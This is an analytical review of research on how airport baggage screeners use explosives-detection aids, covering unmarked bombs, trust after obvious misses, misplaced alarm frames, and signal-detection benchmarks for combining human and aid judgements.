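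Screeners missed 83% of the unmarked bombs in notebooks and 60% of those in other devices, a gap about as wide as the one between bags and trays. But across all the bombs, marked and unmarked, the kind of device made no reliable difference to detection. One possible explanation is that the few notebook bombs the aid left unmarked were unusually hard to detect.

X-ray experts placed the red frames by hand, and the paper reports no check that the unmarked bombs were as hard to see as the marked ones. If the experts tended to leave the harder bombs unmarked, screeners would have missed more of them even if the lack of a frame had no effect. If they tended to leave the easier ones unmarked, the lack of a frame could have had a larger effect than the results suggest.

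The choice of false alarms also made the aid's marks much less informative for devices. All 34 false alarms fell on the 48 harmless devices, so the aid marked 71% of harmless devices, compared with 75% of devices with bombs. Excluding devices with guns and knives, 12 of the 46 marked devices contained a bomb (26%), as did 4 of the 18 unmarked ones (22%). Across the whole test, only 4 of the 338 unmarked images contained a bomb, or about 1%. The lack of a mark was therefore good evidence that an average image contained no bomb, but almost no evidence that a laptop didn't. A screener who knew only the aid's overall hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 9% could easily have placed too much trust in an unmarked image of a laptop.

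A better test would show everyone the same bomb images but have the aid mark a given bomb for some screeners and not for others. It would also need an unaided group for every condition. The effect of leaving a bomb unmarked would be the difference between how often unaided screeners found it and how often aided screeners found it without a mark. Eye tracking could show whether screeners who missed a bomb had looked at it.

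### Bombs that screeners can recognise

Unmarked bombs were much less of a problem in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, where the bombs were not built into electronics and screeners could recognise their parts. The aid left 16 of the 64 bombs unmarked, and the three groups found 93%, 92% and 90% of all the bombs.

The paper does not give a separate hit rate for the unmarked bombs, but a minimum follows from the overall rates. The best group found 93% of the 64 bombs, or about 59.5 per screener. Even if they found all 48 marked bombs, they must also have found about 11.5 of the 16 unmarked ones, or 72%. The same calculation gives 68% for the group that found 92% of all bombs and 60% for the group that found 90%. These figures rise if screeners missed any marked bombs, reaching 75–87% if they missed 5% of them.

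Screeners missed at most 28–40% of the unmarked bombs in the 2025 experiment, compared with 60% and 82% in the 2022 experiment. The aid had the same hit rate and a similar false alarm rate in both. The obvious difference is how easily screeners could recognise the bombs.

Other factors may have contributed. In 2025, 16 of the 454 unmarked images (about 3.5%) contained a bomb, so a missing mark was weaker evidence of safety than in 2022. The researchers also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which would have raised the averages a little. This experiment had no unaided group either, so it can't rule out that the lack of marks led screeners to miss some bombs they would otherwise have found.

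The 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Screeners with the part-time aid found at least 79% of complete bombs, although the aid marked only 21% of them. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must have found at least 73% of the unmarked ones.

None of this shows whether the missing marks caused the misses in 2022. Whether screeners rely on the aid when they can't judge an image themselves or ignore it altogether, they should miss more unmarked bombs when the bombs are hard to see. But the later results do count against a general claim that screeners stop looking when the aid marks nothing, because most of them reported an unmarked bomb that they could recognise.

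### When the aid misses something obvious

Screeners who recognise a bomb that the aid has missed may trust the aid less afterwards. *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) reports two experiments in which people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. In the first, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

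In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult ones and disagreed with it more. They became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

Screeners and explosives detection systems rely on different evidence, so a threat that is easy for one to find may be hard for the other. The software may miss a bomb with its wires in plain view and still detect a charge hidden in a laptop. A screener who sees it miss the obvious bomb may assume it is even worse at finding hidden ones, as a human colleague usually would be, and so dismiss a true alarm on the laptop.

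The trust ratings from 2025 are compatible with this. Screeners had seen the aid miss bombs that most of them could recognise, and rated their trust in it at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Huegli and colleagues note that ratings were higher in an earlier study with an aid that never missed a target, and suggest that their screeners judged the aid by how well it detected bombs. The two studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

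Operators may find it hard to trust an aid again after it misses a few obvious threats. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave people an aid that identified faults in a system they were supervising, and found that the aid's failures affected people's trust more than its correct recommendations did. Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling operators specifically what an aid cannot do, so that they can better judge when it is more accurate than they are.

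This may become more important as airports adopt software that also detects guns and knives. A screener has no reason to trust an explosives detector less because it doesn't mark a kitchen knife. But if the software is supposed to detect knives, a knife it fails to mark is an obvious miss, and the screener may be less inclined to believe its next alarm on a laptop.

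## Alarms that point to the wrong place

A miscue, such as a red frame around cheese in a bag that also holds a knife, draws the screener's attention away from the real target, which the screener still has to find.

### Why the search may end at the frame

Psychologists had measured how misleading cues impair detection long before airports used these aids. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, describes experiments from 1980 by Posner and colleagues in which people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue indicated where a target would probably appear. When the target appeared somewhere else, they detected it less accurately than when the cue gave no hint of its location. They had to withdraw their attention from the cued location before they could move it to the target.

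This delay should matter little when a bag stays on the screen for several seconds. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) use a long-established formula for the time it takes to search through similar objects one at a time. The search takes *a* + *nT*/2 seconds on average, where *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time to check and reject one, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because the searcher finds the target about halfway through, on average. A correct cue cuts the time to *a* + *T*, since the searcher has only one object to check. With 48 objects and their estimate of 0.4 seconds per object, that saves about nine seconds.

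A wrong cue may do more harm in baggage screening than the formula predicts. The formula gives a delay of only *T*, or 0.4 seconds, for a searcher who rejects the marked object and then searches everything else as usual. But it assumes that there is a target and that the searcher continues until finding it. A baggage screener doesn't know whether there is a target, and nearly every bag is harmless, so the screener has to decide when to stop looking. After identifying the marked object, the screener may feel that the search is finished.

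Radiologists who find one abnormality in a scan sometimes miss another. Huegli and colleagues point out that such errors are more frequent when the missed target looks unlike the first one. The parallel with miscues is imperfect, because a screener who rejects a frame hasn't found anything. But the two cases are similar in that a missed knife looks very different from the suspicious lump the screener has just examined.

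### Marking a place or warning about the whole bag

Psychologists call a mark on a particular object a direct cue, and a warning about the whole image, such as a coloured border, an indirect cue. An indirect cue cannot point to the wrong place in the image, but it leaves the person to do all the searching.

In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan compared the two kinds of cue by having students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images. According to Huegli and colleagues, direct cues helped the students, especially when the aid was reliable. They also report that the students missed most of the knives when the aid marked something else.

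In a 2005 dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, Goh compared a green circle around a suspicious object with a green border around the whole image. People made better use of the circle, and their performance improved when it was made more reliable, whereas a more reliable border hardly helped. When Goh took the aids away, people who had used one did better than people who had worked unaided from the start, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. They may have learned what the targets looked like, since eye-movement recordings showed that people with the circle spent longer inspecting the targets than people with the border. A direct cue that is usually right therefore seems to give the searcher good practice, but it hinders the search when it draws the eyes to the wrong place.

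An ordinary frame appears only when the aid has raised an alarm, so it indicates both that the aid has detected something and where to look. Liechty separated these two kinds of information. One aid put a yellow circle on every image, whether or not it contained a knife, so the circle indicated only where to look. It covered about a fifth of an average image. The other aid put a red border around the image to recommend stopping the bag, or a green one to recommend passing it. Thirty people from a university community used aids that were 90% reliable, and another thirty used aids that were 60% reliable. Everyone also did the task unaided. Half the images contained a knife, and each image stayed on the screen for 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 milliseconds before a jumble of other bags replaced it.

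Varying the viewing time makes it possible to distinguish a faster search from a better one. Liechty fitted a curve to each person's results:

d′ = *A*(1 − e^(−(*t* − *I*)/*R*))

Here *t* is the viewing time and *I* is the time a person needs before doing better than guessing. *R* determines how gradually performance then rises, and *A* is the level at which it stops rising. A cue that only saved time would reduce *I* or *R* without changing *A*.

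The 90% aids showed the opposite pattern. The average *A* was 2.98 with the circle, 2.62 with the border and 2.39 without an aid, while *I* and *R* together showed no reliable change. Only the difference between the circle and no aid was well supported. According to the dissertation's abstract, the circle brought a larger improvement than the border, but a direct comparison of d′ found no reliable difference between them. Liechty suggests that the circle let people check their decisions within a small area. If so, people were relying on it for accuracy as well as speed, and a misplaced circle could lead to wrong decisions as well as time lost looking elsewhere.

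With the 60% aids, the circle was in the wrong place for 40% of the knives, and the benefit disappeared, with neither aid raising d′ above the unaided level. The gap between the 90% and 60% groups was larger for the circle than for the border, as expected if misplaced circles misled people. However, the averages combine images with correct and misplaced circles. People may have gained from the correct circles and lost about as much from the misplaced ones, or they may have ignored the circle altogether.

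The test may also have made a misplaced circle easier to ignore. Every image with a knife contained the same knife, which participants had seen beforehand, and its centre was always within 2.8 degrees of the middle of an image about 15 degrees across. A person who noticed this could skip most of the bag, so a misplaced circle would have little effect on their search.

### The arrow that students followed

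People may be least inclined to check the cue that helps them most. Warden and colleagues tested this with 56 psychology students, who each searched for targets among 48 toy-block objects arranged in a half-circle around them. Before each search, an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room, showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then searched unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the target, an overhead map with the target highlighted, or the picture of the target, which stayed in view.

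For half the students, 17% of the cues were wrong. On those trials, the target was replaced by an object that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The arrow and the map pointed to this substitute, and the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

A correct arrow saved about 10 seconds compared with an unaided search, and students chose correctly 89% of the time. When the arrow was wrong, only 13% of their choices were correct. Searches with the picture were slower than searches with no cue, and accuracy was 80% when the target was there and 43% when it wasn't. (One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the last figure, but the paper also puts the error rate at about 60%, which fits 43% better.) Students took longer to respond to a wrong arrow than to a correct one, so some of them probably sensed that something was off, even though they usually chose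 the substitute.

Warden and colleagues attribute this to the realism of an arrow that seems to exist in the room. The map counts against that explanation, because it was an ordinary flat display and students made errors by following it almost as often. Both the arrow and the map identified a location and left students to compare the object with a remembered picture, whereas students with the picture cue could compare the two directly. The picture may have helped mainly by making the substitute easier to recognise. The evidence is also limited, since each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind.

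These errors were false alarms rather than miscues, because the real target was not elsewhere in the room. They show how readily people accept a marked object but not what they do after rejecting one. Warden and colleagues also cite earlier military experiments closer to the problem of miscues, in which people whose headsets cued one target were more likely to overlook other, uncued high-priority threats. Highlighting that varies with the software's confidence, discussed in the section on rules, displays and training, might make people less ready to accept a doubtful mark.

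### A bomb detector and 32 knives

The best evidence on miscues in airport screening comes from a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues. They tested 112 professional screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed all the trials. Each screener judged 534 colour images, with up to 15 seconds per image and a ten-minute break halfway through. To stop a bag, the screener had to click on the suspected threat, so a screener who stopped a bag because the aid had framed a piece of cheese was not credited with finding the knife beside it.

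Besides the 64 bombs, the images contained 32 guns and 32 knives, never more than one of these items to a bag. The groups differed only in where the aid's 32 wrong alarms fell:

| | False alarm group | Mixed group | Miscue group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames on harmless bags | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Frames on bags with a gun | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Frames on bags with a knife | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrongly marked bags that held a gun or knife | 0% | 50% | 100% |

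Earlier studies had looked at aids that missed the kind of target they were supposed to detect. Here, the aid was never meant to find guns or knives, so in principle its alarms had no bearing on whether a bag contained one. Even so, screeners in the mixed and miscue groups found knives less often than those in the false alarm group, by about 8 percentage points.

The 8-point loss probably understates the effect of a single miscue, because it is an average over all 32 knives. Only half of the knives had a misleading frame in the miscue group, and only a quarter did in the mixed group. If the loss was 8 points in both groups and came entirely from bags with a miscue, a miscue lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points in the miscue group and 32 in the mixed group. The true effect may be smaller, because 14% of unmarked bags held a gun or knife in the false alarm group, compared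 with 7% in the miscue group. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rarer, so the miscue group may also have missed a few more of the unmarked knives.

Miscues reduced the detection of guns less than the detection of knives. Guns are larger and vary less in shape, and screeners found them faster and more often. The miscue group found about as many guns as the false alarm group. The mixed group found fewer, which is puzzling because it had only half as many miscues as the miscue group.

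Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscue group adapted. In that group's test, a wrong alarm always meant that there was a gun or knife somewhere else, so a screener who noticed this would know to keep looking. In the mixed group's test, a wrong alarm meant this only half the time. This explanation is plausible, but the result could also be due to chance. Each group had only about 33 screeners, and the mixed group also had the lowest hit rate for bombs, on which there were no miscues. That difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but it would be consistent with the mixed group happening to include a few weaker screeners.

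The type of wrong alarm did not reliably change how many harmless bags the screeners stopped or how long they took to clear them, even though the aid marked 32 of these bags in one group and none in another. Miscues led screeners to miss more weapons, which a manager who watched only the queue and the number of secondary searches would not have noticed.

### Rejecting the frame and still missing the knife

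Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners recognised most of the miscues. The miscue group accepted fewer wrong alarms than the other two groups. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which counted an alarm as accepted only if the screener clicked on the marked object. In a bag with a miscue, a screener who found the knife could click on the knife instead. Still, the screeners clearly examined the marked objects and usually judged them correctly, so teaching them to recognise false alarms better would not necessarily help them find the knives.

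Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the missed knives either. Screeners typically needed only about 3.4 of the 15 available seconds to report a bomb, so they had time to look again at most bags. Huegli and colleagues propose that a miscue makes screeners stop searching. However, the three groups took about equally long on images with guns and knives, whereas screeners who stopped searching might be expected to answer sooner.

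That result does not rule out screeners stopping their search early. If a screener spends a second and a half on the frame and then that much less than usual on the rest of the bag, the total time stays the same. The response times for knives also combine marked and unmarked bags, which could hide a change in either.

Alternatively, screeners may have kept searching, but less well. A knife seen edge-on is a thin line that is easy to mistake for part of something else. A screener who has just been deciding whether a lump is explosive may look straight at that line and not recognise it. Stopping early and failing to recognise the knife would call for different remedies. Requiring screeners to look over the whole image again after rejecting a frame could help if they had stopped early, but it would help less if they had already looked at the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest using eye tracking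 to find out whether a miscue cuts the search short or impairs detection.

The screeners in the miscue group had an unusually good reason to keep searching a bag after rejecting a frame. Every frame in their test, right or wrong, was on a bag they should have stopped. The researchers had told them that wrong alarms could fall on bags with guns or knives, though not how often, and they could learn from 66 practice images with feedback. At an airport, a screener who rejects a frame will hardly ever find a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Over months of work, screeners learn to expect nothing more, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at airports than in their experiment.

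Miscues should be less common at an airport, though. If the aid marks something harmless in 6–20 of every 100 bags that contain a knife, as estimated earlier, and each miscue lowers the chance of finding the knife by 16–32 points, screeners would miss between one and six more of those 100 knives. Machines that raise fewer false alarms should also miscue less often, which would reduce this number. The estimate is rough and ignores how rare real weapons are, but it suggests that miscues from explosives detectors are a modest problem for knives and a smaller one for guns.

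Huegli and colleagues want the first screener to examine the image for guns, knives and bombs even if every marked bag goes to secondary search. This matters for miscues, because a colleague who only swabs the marked bag for traces of explosive will miss a knife inside it.

### When the aid also looks for knives

Earlier studies found larger effects than this one, both in Goh's students and in radiologists whose software marked the wrong part of a mammogram. Huegli and colleagues suggest that colour images helped their screeners, since the earlier studies used black and white ones. Another likely reason is that the aids in the earlier studies searched for the same things as the people using them. A screener knows that an explosives detector does not detect knives and that finding them is the screener's own job, but a student whose knife-detection aid marks one harmless object could reasonably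 assume the rest of the bag is clear.

Screeners at airports that install software to detect guns and knives will face a situation more like the students'. Chavaillaz and colleagues give the example of a pen that looks like a knife seen from an unusual angle. If the software marks the pen and misses a real knife under a laptop, the screener has to dismiss a fairly convincing false alarm and then search the rest of the bag, even though the software marked nothing else in it. The number of frames may also matter. No image in the 2025 experiment had more than one frame, but a bag that passes through detectors for explosives, guns and knives could have several, and each takes time and attention to check.

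CASRA announced an eye-tracking experiment on this newer software but gave no results. The experiment was meant to test how much a correct mark improves detection, whether officers do worse when the software misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less than they would without it. These aims don't include studying frames on the wrong object, although recordings of how long officers look at a threat would be useful for that. If officers often reject the pen and never look at the knife, they are probably stopping their search because of the frame. If they look at the knife and still pass the bag, they need more help recognising it.

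## How well people combine an aid's advice with their own judgement

An inspector who accepts a false alarm, or clears a bomb that the aid has left unmarked, has made an error but may still have been right to give the aid so much weight. If the aid is right much more often than the inspector, even a sensible inspector will repeat some of its mistakes. Researchers therefore judge how well people use an aid by comparing their results with the best they could have achieved with the same advice and the same ability to read the image.

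Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used seven benchmarks to assess how well people combine an aid's advice with their own judgement. Each benchmark is a rule for combining two opinions, and predicts the joint d′ of person and aid from how well each performs alone.

### Rules for combining two opinions

The benchmarks treat the person and the aid as the same kind of detector. Each assesses the strength of evidence for a target in an image and reports a target if that strength exceeds a criterion. Over many images, the strength of evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless images and one for images with a target, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The benchmarks also assume independent errors, so a harmless bag that fools the aid is no more likely than any other harmless bag to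 fool the person.

The best rule needs an aid that passes on its strength of evidence and not just a yes or no. The person multiplies each strength by a weight and adds the two together. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the peaks of the combined curves are *w*₁d′₁ + *w*₂d′₂ apart, and the combined standard deviation is √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). The first divided by the second is the joint d′. It is largest when each detector's weight is proportional to its own d′, which gives

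d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

This rule is called optimal weighting, and no other rule does better under these assumptions. With equal weights, the joint d′ is (d′person + d′aid)/√2, which matches the optimal d′ if the person and the aid are equally good and is lower otherwise. When the weaker detector's d′ is less than about 41% of the stronger one's, equal weighting is worse than ignoring the weaker one.

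An explosives detection system gives only a yes or a no. The best response is then to shift the criterion, accepting weaker evidence in the image after an alarm and demanding stronger evidence when there is none. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985. *Online Supplement 1* to Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), *Leaving money on the table*, gives the ideal criterion when both kinds of error cost the same:

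c = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′person

Here *p* is the probability of a target given the aid's advice, and *c* is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the person's two curves. *c* is negative when the criterion is lenient and positive when it is strict.

Under one cruder rule, a person who knows whether they or the aid is more accurate always follows the more accurate one. Under another, a target is reported whenever either the person or the aid detects one. Two more rules settle disagreements at random. In the coin flip, the person sides with the aid half the time. In probability matching, the person sides with the aid as often as it is right, so 93% of the time for an aid that is 93% accurate. But if the aid is more accurate than the person, and the person knows nothing else about the disagreement, they would do better to side with the aid every time.

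The table applies the rules to a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.95 (a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 7%). H stands for a hit rate. The same formulas give the joint false alarm rate when false alarm rates replace the hit rates, and the joint d′ follows from the joint hit and false alarm rates.

| Rule | Joint performance | d′ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting (graded advice) | d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²) | 3.31 |
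| Equal weighting (graded advice) | d′ = (d′person + d′aid)/√2 | 3.15 |
| Ideal shift of criterion | H = Haid × H(after alarm) + (1 − Haid) × H(after no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Follow the better judge | d′ = the larger of the two | 2.95 |
| Probability matching | H = *R* × Haid + (1 − *R*) × Hperson, where *R* is the aid's accuracy | 2.80 |
| Report a target if either does | H = 1 − (1 − Hperson)(1 − Haid) | 2.73 |
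| Coin flip | H = (Hperson + Haid)/2 | 2.09 |

In X-ray screening, the curve for targets seems to be wider than the one for harmless bags, so a screener's d′ can change just because the screener becomes stricter. The benchmarks are therefore approximate for real bags.

### An ideal person who misses most of the aid's errors

Suppose the person in the table judges 1,000 images, half of which contain a target, and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The aid alone would get 70 images wrong, 35 of them false alarms and 35 misses. The person alone would get about 227 wrong.

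After an alarm, the probability of a target is 93%, so the ideal criterion is −1.72. Harmless images average −0.75 on this scale. The ideal person therefore dismisses an alarm only when the image looks almost one standard deviation less suspicious than the average harmless image. Only about one in six harmless images falls below that criterion, so the ideal person accepts about 83% of the aid's false alarms. By the same calculation in reverse, the ideal person overlooks about 83% of the targets that the aid misses.

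This person corrects 11 or 12 of the aid's 70 errors and wrongly overrules about 6 of its 930 correct verdicts, leaving about 65 errors. The joint d′ is 3.03, compared with 2.95 for the aid alone, so even perfect use of the advice is barely better than copying it.

Trying harder to catch the aid's errors would increase the total number of errors. If the same person shifted the criterion far enough to catch half of the aid's 70 errors, they would also overrule about 62 correct verdicts. Together with the 35 errors they missed, that makes about 97, more than the aid makes alone.

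Someone who catches few of an aid's errors is therefore not necessarily misusing it. The screeners who missed 60% and 82% of unmarked bombs inside electronics, for instance, could have been using their aid well. To tell, researchers also need to know how often people overrule correct advice, or how well they do without the aid. Someone with a d′ of 3 who used the aid in this example perfectly would accept only about 26% of its false alarms. If that person accepted 83%, it would be a clear sign of over-reliance.

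Small gains are usual when the person and the aid differ greatly in ability. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible joint d′ for many pairs, allowing the designer to choose the aid's alarm threshold as well. For a person with a d′ of 1, an equally good aid raises it to about 1.3. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 raises it only to 1.08. If the aid has a d′ of 2, the pair reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to it. They also offer a convenient approximation:

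d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

The last term is roughly the loss from reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or no. Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the effect of giving the aid too much or too little weight. If the two detectors are about equally good, misplaced trust mostly wastes the possible gain from combining them. If one is much better, a fairly small error in trust can make the pair perform worse than the better one alone.

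An airport might still want a human screener who adds almost nothing to bomb detection, because someone has to look for guns and knives.

### How close people come

Bartlett and McCarley tested 113 people recruited at Flinders University in Australia. Participants saw squares of blue and orange dots and had to say which colour was more common, which was difficult because the split was only about 52 to 48. As a cover story, the researchers told them they were sorting two strains of a mineral. Each person judged 100 squares unaided and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and showed them after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

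The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average, from around 2 to around 2.6 or 2.7. With the aid, they were right about 90% of the time, but they would have scored higher by always giving the aid's answer. The model in which people shift their criterion ideally overestimated their d′ by 0.69, and the model in which they follow the better judge overestimated it by 0.29. The probability-matching model came closest, with an estimate 0.11 too high, while the coin-flip model's estimate was 0.27 too low.

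In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and people could have done far better by using it. Even a rough rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and their own judgement when it was low, should have helped. But they gained no more from these aids than from the one that only named a colour. Awarding points for correct answers didn't help noticeably either. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* reports that changing how the aid presents its advice made no difference, which weakens the case for the display remedies discussed later.

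Although probability matching predicted participants' d′ fairly well, they were probably not using it. Someone using it would side with the aid in 93% of disagreements, which requires an extremely lenient criterion after one answer from the aid and an extremely strict one after the other. The participants' criteria shifted in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, averaging −0.54 and 0.60 when the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19.

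Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model in which each person defers to the aid at random, at their own fixed rate. It matched the data as well as a model in which people shift their criterion too little, but only if the rates were spread evenly from never deferring to always deferring. Bartlett and McCarley find it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

If people shift their criterion, they will overrule the aid when the evidence in the image is strong, whereas if they defer at random, they are equally likely to overrule it on clear and doubtful images. Results from professional screeners favour the shifting criterion. Someone who settles disagreements at random, with equal odds, cannot report more than half of the targets that the aid misses. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners found at least 60–72% of the bombs that the aid failed to mark, which they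 could recognise by their parts. They found far fewer when the bombs were hidden in electronics. Although this comparison is between experiments, the difference is hard to explain if screeners were deferring to the aid regardless of what they saw.

People use an aid even less efficiently with baggage images than with coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people whether coloured X-ray images of bags contained a knife. People did the task unaided and with a 93% accurate aid that gave its verdict as text. Over three experiments, the researchers varied whether the verdict came before or after the image, how certain people could be about the target, and how often a target was present. Aided performance was similar throughout and came closest to the coin flip, the least efficient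 of the benchmarks. At that benchmark, the person in the example above would be right 85% of the time with an aid that is right 93% of the time.

One possible reason is that a text verdict gives no location. A person who is told there is a knife in a bag but can't find it has to decide whether the aid or their own search failed, and may trust the search too much. Goh's students made better use of a circle around the object than of a border around the whole image, which fits this explanation, but Boskemper and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of cue. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found the same pattern outside search, with results again closest to the least efficient rules when people used an aid to compare faces.

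People seem to waste more of an aid's help as that help becomes more valuable. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues gave 127 people aids of differing reliability on easier or harder versions of a detection task. They always performed below the ideal, and the gap was widest with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) reports a similar result with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People came close to the ideal with the 60% reliable aid, mainly because the ideal was to give its advice little weight.

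The formula for the ideal criterion may explain this. With targets in half the images, a person with a d′ of 1.5 should have criteria about 0.5 standard deviations apart for an aid that is 60% accurate, and 4.2 apart for one that is 96% accurate. A modest shift is therefore about right for the weaker aid but much too small for the better one. The ideal distance also grows as the person's d′ falls, because the formula divides by d′. Someone who can hardly see the target should therefore rely very heavily on the aid, but people apparently don't rely on it enough.

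In most of these laboratory tasks, people gave a good aid too little weight, which fits poorly with the common worry that people trust machines too much. Meyer and Kuchar found the same in earlier experiments, but they also found that people kept following useless aids, whose advice had no relation to the truth.

### How unreliable an aid can be before it stops helping

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from earlier studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Wickens and Colcombe, who cite their work, put the threshold at around 75% accuracy, or a d′ of about 1.35. Below that threshold, people may keep relying on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

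An ideal person would have no such threshold, because they would give a bad aid little or no weight and so would never do worse with it than without it. The threshold is an estimate of how people actually behave, averaged over various tasks. Results with very poor aids fit it reasonably well. The 60% aid in *Ironic efficiency* did not improve people's performance, and neither did the 60% aids that Liechty tested on people looking for knives. But both experiments skipped the range around 75%, so they do little to confirm where the threshold is.

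One number probably can't apply to every job. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, an aid with a d′ of 1.35 could raise a person with the same d′ to about 1.76, but a person with a d′ of 3 to at most 3.10. Even a small mistake in weighing the advice would wipe out the more skilled person's gain. An aid that is well worth having for bombs in laptops could therefore be useless or even harmful for bombs in plain view. The standard and strict aids that Hügli and colleagues tested likewise helped much more with bare explosives than with complete bombs.

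The two forms of the threshold can also disagree when targets are rare. The part-time aid from the same experiment had an accuracy of about 89%, which was above the accuracy threshold, but its d′ of 0.8 was below the d′ threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a related problem when it looked for a valid standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, because the software's accuracy could be very high or very low depending on how analysts calculated it.

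An aid above the threshold may still perform better alone than with a person. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, every participant had an aid well above the threshold. On average, participants did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone. For an airport choosing between on-screen alarm resolution and automated decision, comparing aided screeners with the aid alone matters as much as comparing them with unaided screeners.

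### Rare targets, unequal costs and shared errors

The worked example assumed that half the images contained a target and that both errors cost the same, neither of which is true at an airport. Meyer and Kuchar give the general rule for how strong the evidence must be after an alarm. The person should report a target when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless image, where

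β = [(1 − *P*)/*P*] × *U* × (Faid/Haid)

*P* is the prevalence, *U* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and Haid and Faid are the aid's hit and false alarm rates. When the aid gives no alarm, the last term becomes (1 − Faid)/(1 − Haid). Dividing the logarithm of β by the person's d′ gives the criterion c, as before.

The next table applies this rule to the same person and the same aid in four situations. In every row, the person uses the aid perfectly.

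| Images with a target | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Aid's false alarms accepted | Aid's misses overlooked | True alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 83% | 83% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 10 times | 99% | 29% | almost none |
| 1% | Equal | 2% | almost all | 72% |
| 1% | 99 times | 83% | 83% | 0.7% |

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal person accepts nearly every alarm, much as an airport with automated decision does by rule, but also catches most of the aid's misses by stopping many images it left unmarked. If targets are rare and the two errors are equally bad, the same person dismisses 72% of true alarms, which an observer could mistake for the cry-wolf effect. That policy would produce about 87 errors in 10,000 images, compared with 700 for someone who obeyed the aid. In the last row, the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity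 of targets, so the behaviour is the same as in the first row.

The distance between the person's two criteria is about 3.4 standard deviations in all four rows. Prevalence and the seriousness of each kind of error move both criteria together, so the ideal distance between them depends only on the quality of the aid and the person's own d′. A researcher can therefore check the distance without knowing how bad the screener thinks a missed bomb would be, which makes it a fairer measure than the share of aid errors caught. By this measure, Bartlett and McCarley's participants clearly underused their aid.

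Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator's costs are the same as the whole system's. A screener who is mainly trying to keep the belt moving could be combining the advice and the image perfectly well for their own costs rather than the system's, and training in how to use the aid would not fix this.

Few experiments have varied target prevalence while people used an aid. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people judge the lengths of bars quickly, with targets sometimes common and sometimes rare. The aid raised sensitivity, but people took longer to answer, and a measure of efficiency that accounts for response time showed no benefit.

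The assumption of independent errors makes the benchmarks too generous. If a block of cheese resembles explosive to both the aid and the screener, the screener's opinion adds less than the formulas suggest. For graded evidence with a correlation of *r* between the two detectors, the standard formula for the best joint d′ is

d′ = √[(d′person² + d′aid² − 2*r* × d′person × d′aid)/(1 − *r*²)]

For the person and aid in the example, the best joint d′ falls from 3.31 with no correlation to 3.02 at a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of about 0.51, it is 2.95, the same as the aid's d′ alone, so the person adds nothing.

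People and software share errors on real security images. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of inspectors and a contraband detector on 33,819 X-ray images, which an expert then reviewed. Of the 25,192 images that should have been cleared, the inspectors wrongly rejected 4.9% and the software 19.7%. Both rejected 479 of these images, compared with about 241 expected if their errors were independent. The inspectors wrongly rejected 9.7% of the images on which the software had raised a false alarm and 3.7% of those it had correctly cleared. If the inspectors could see the software's verdicts, some of this agreement may come from following them. The results table has no row for contraband that both missed, so it can't show whether they also tend to miss the same contraband.

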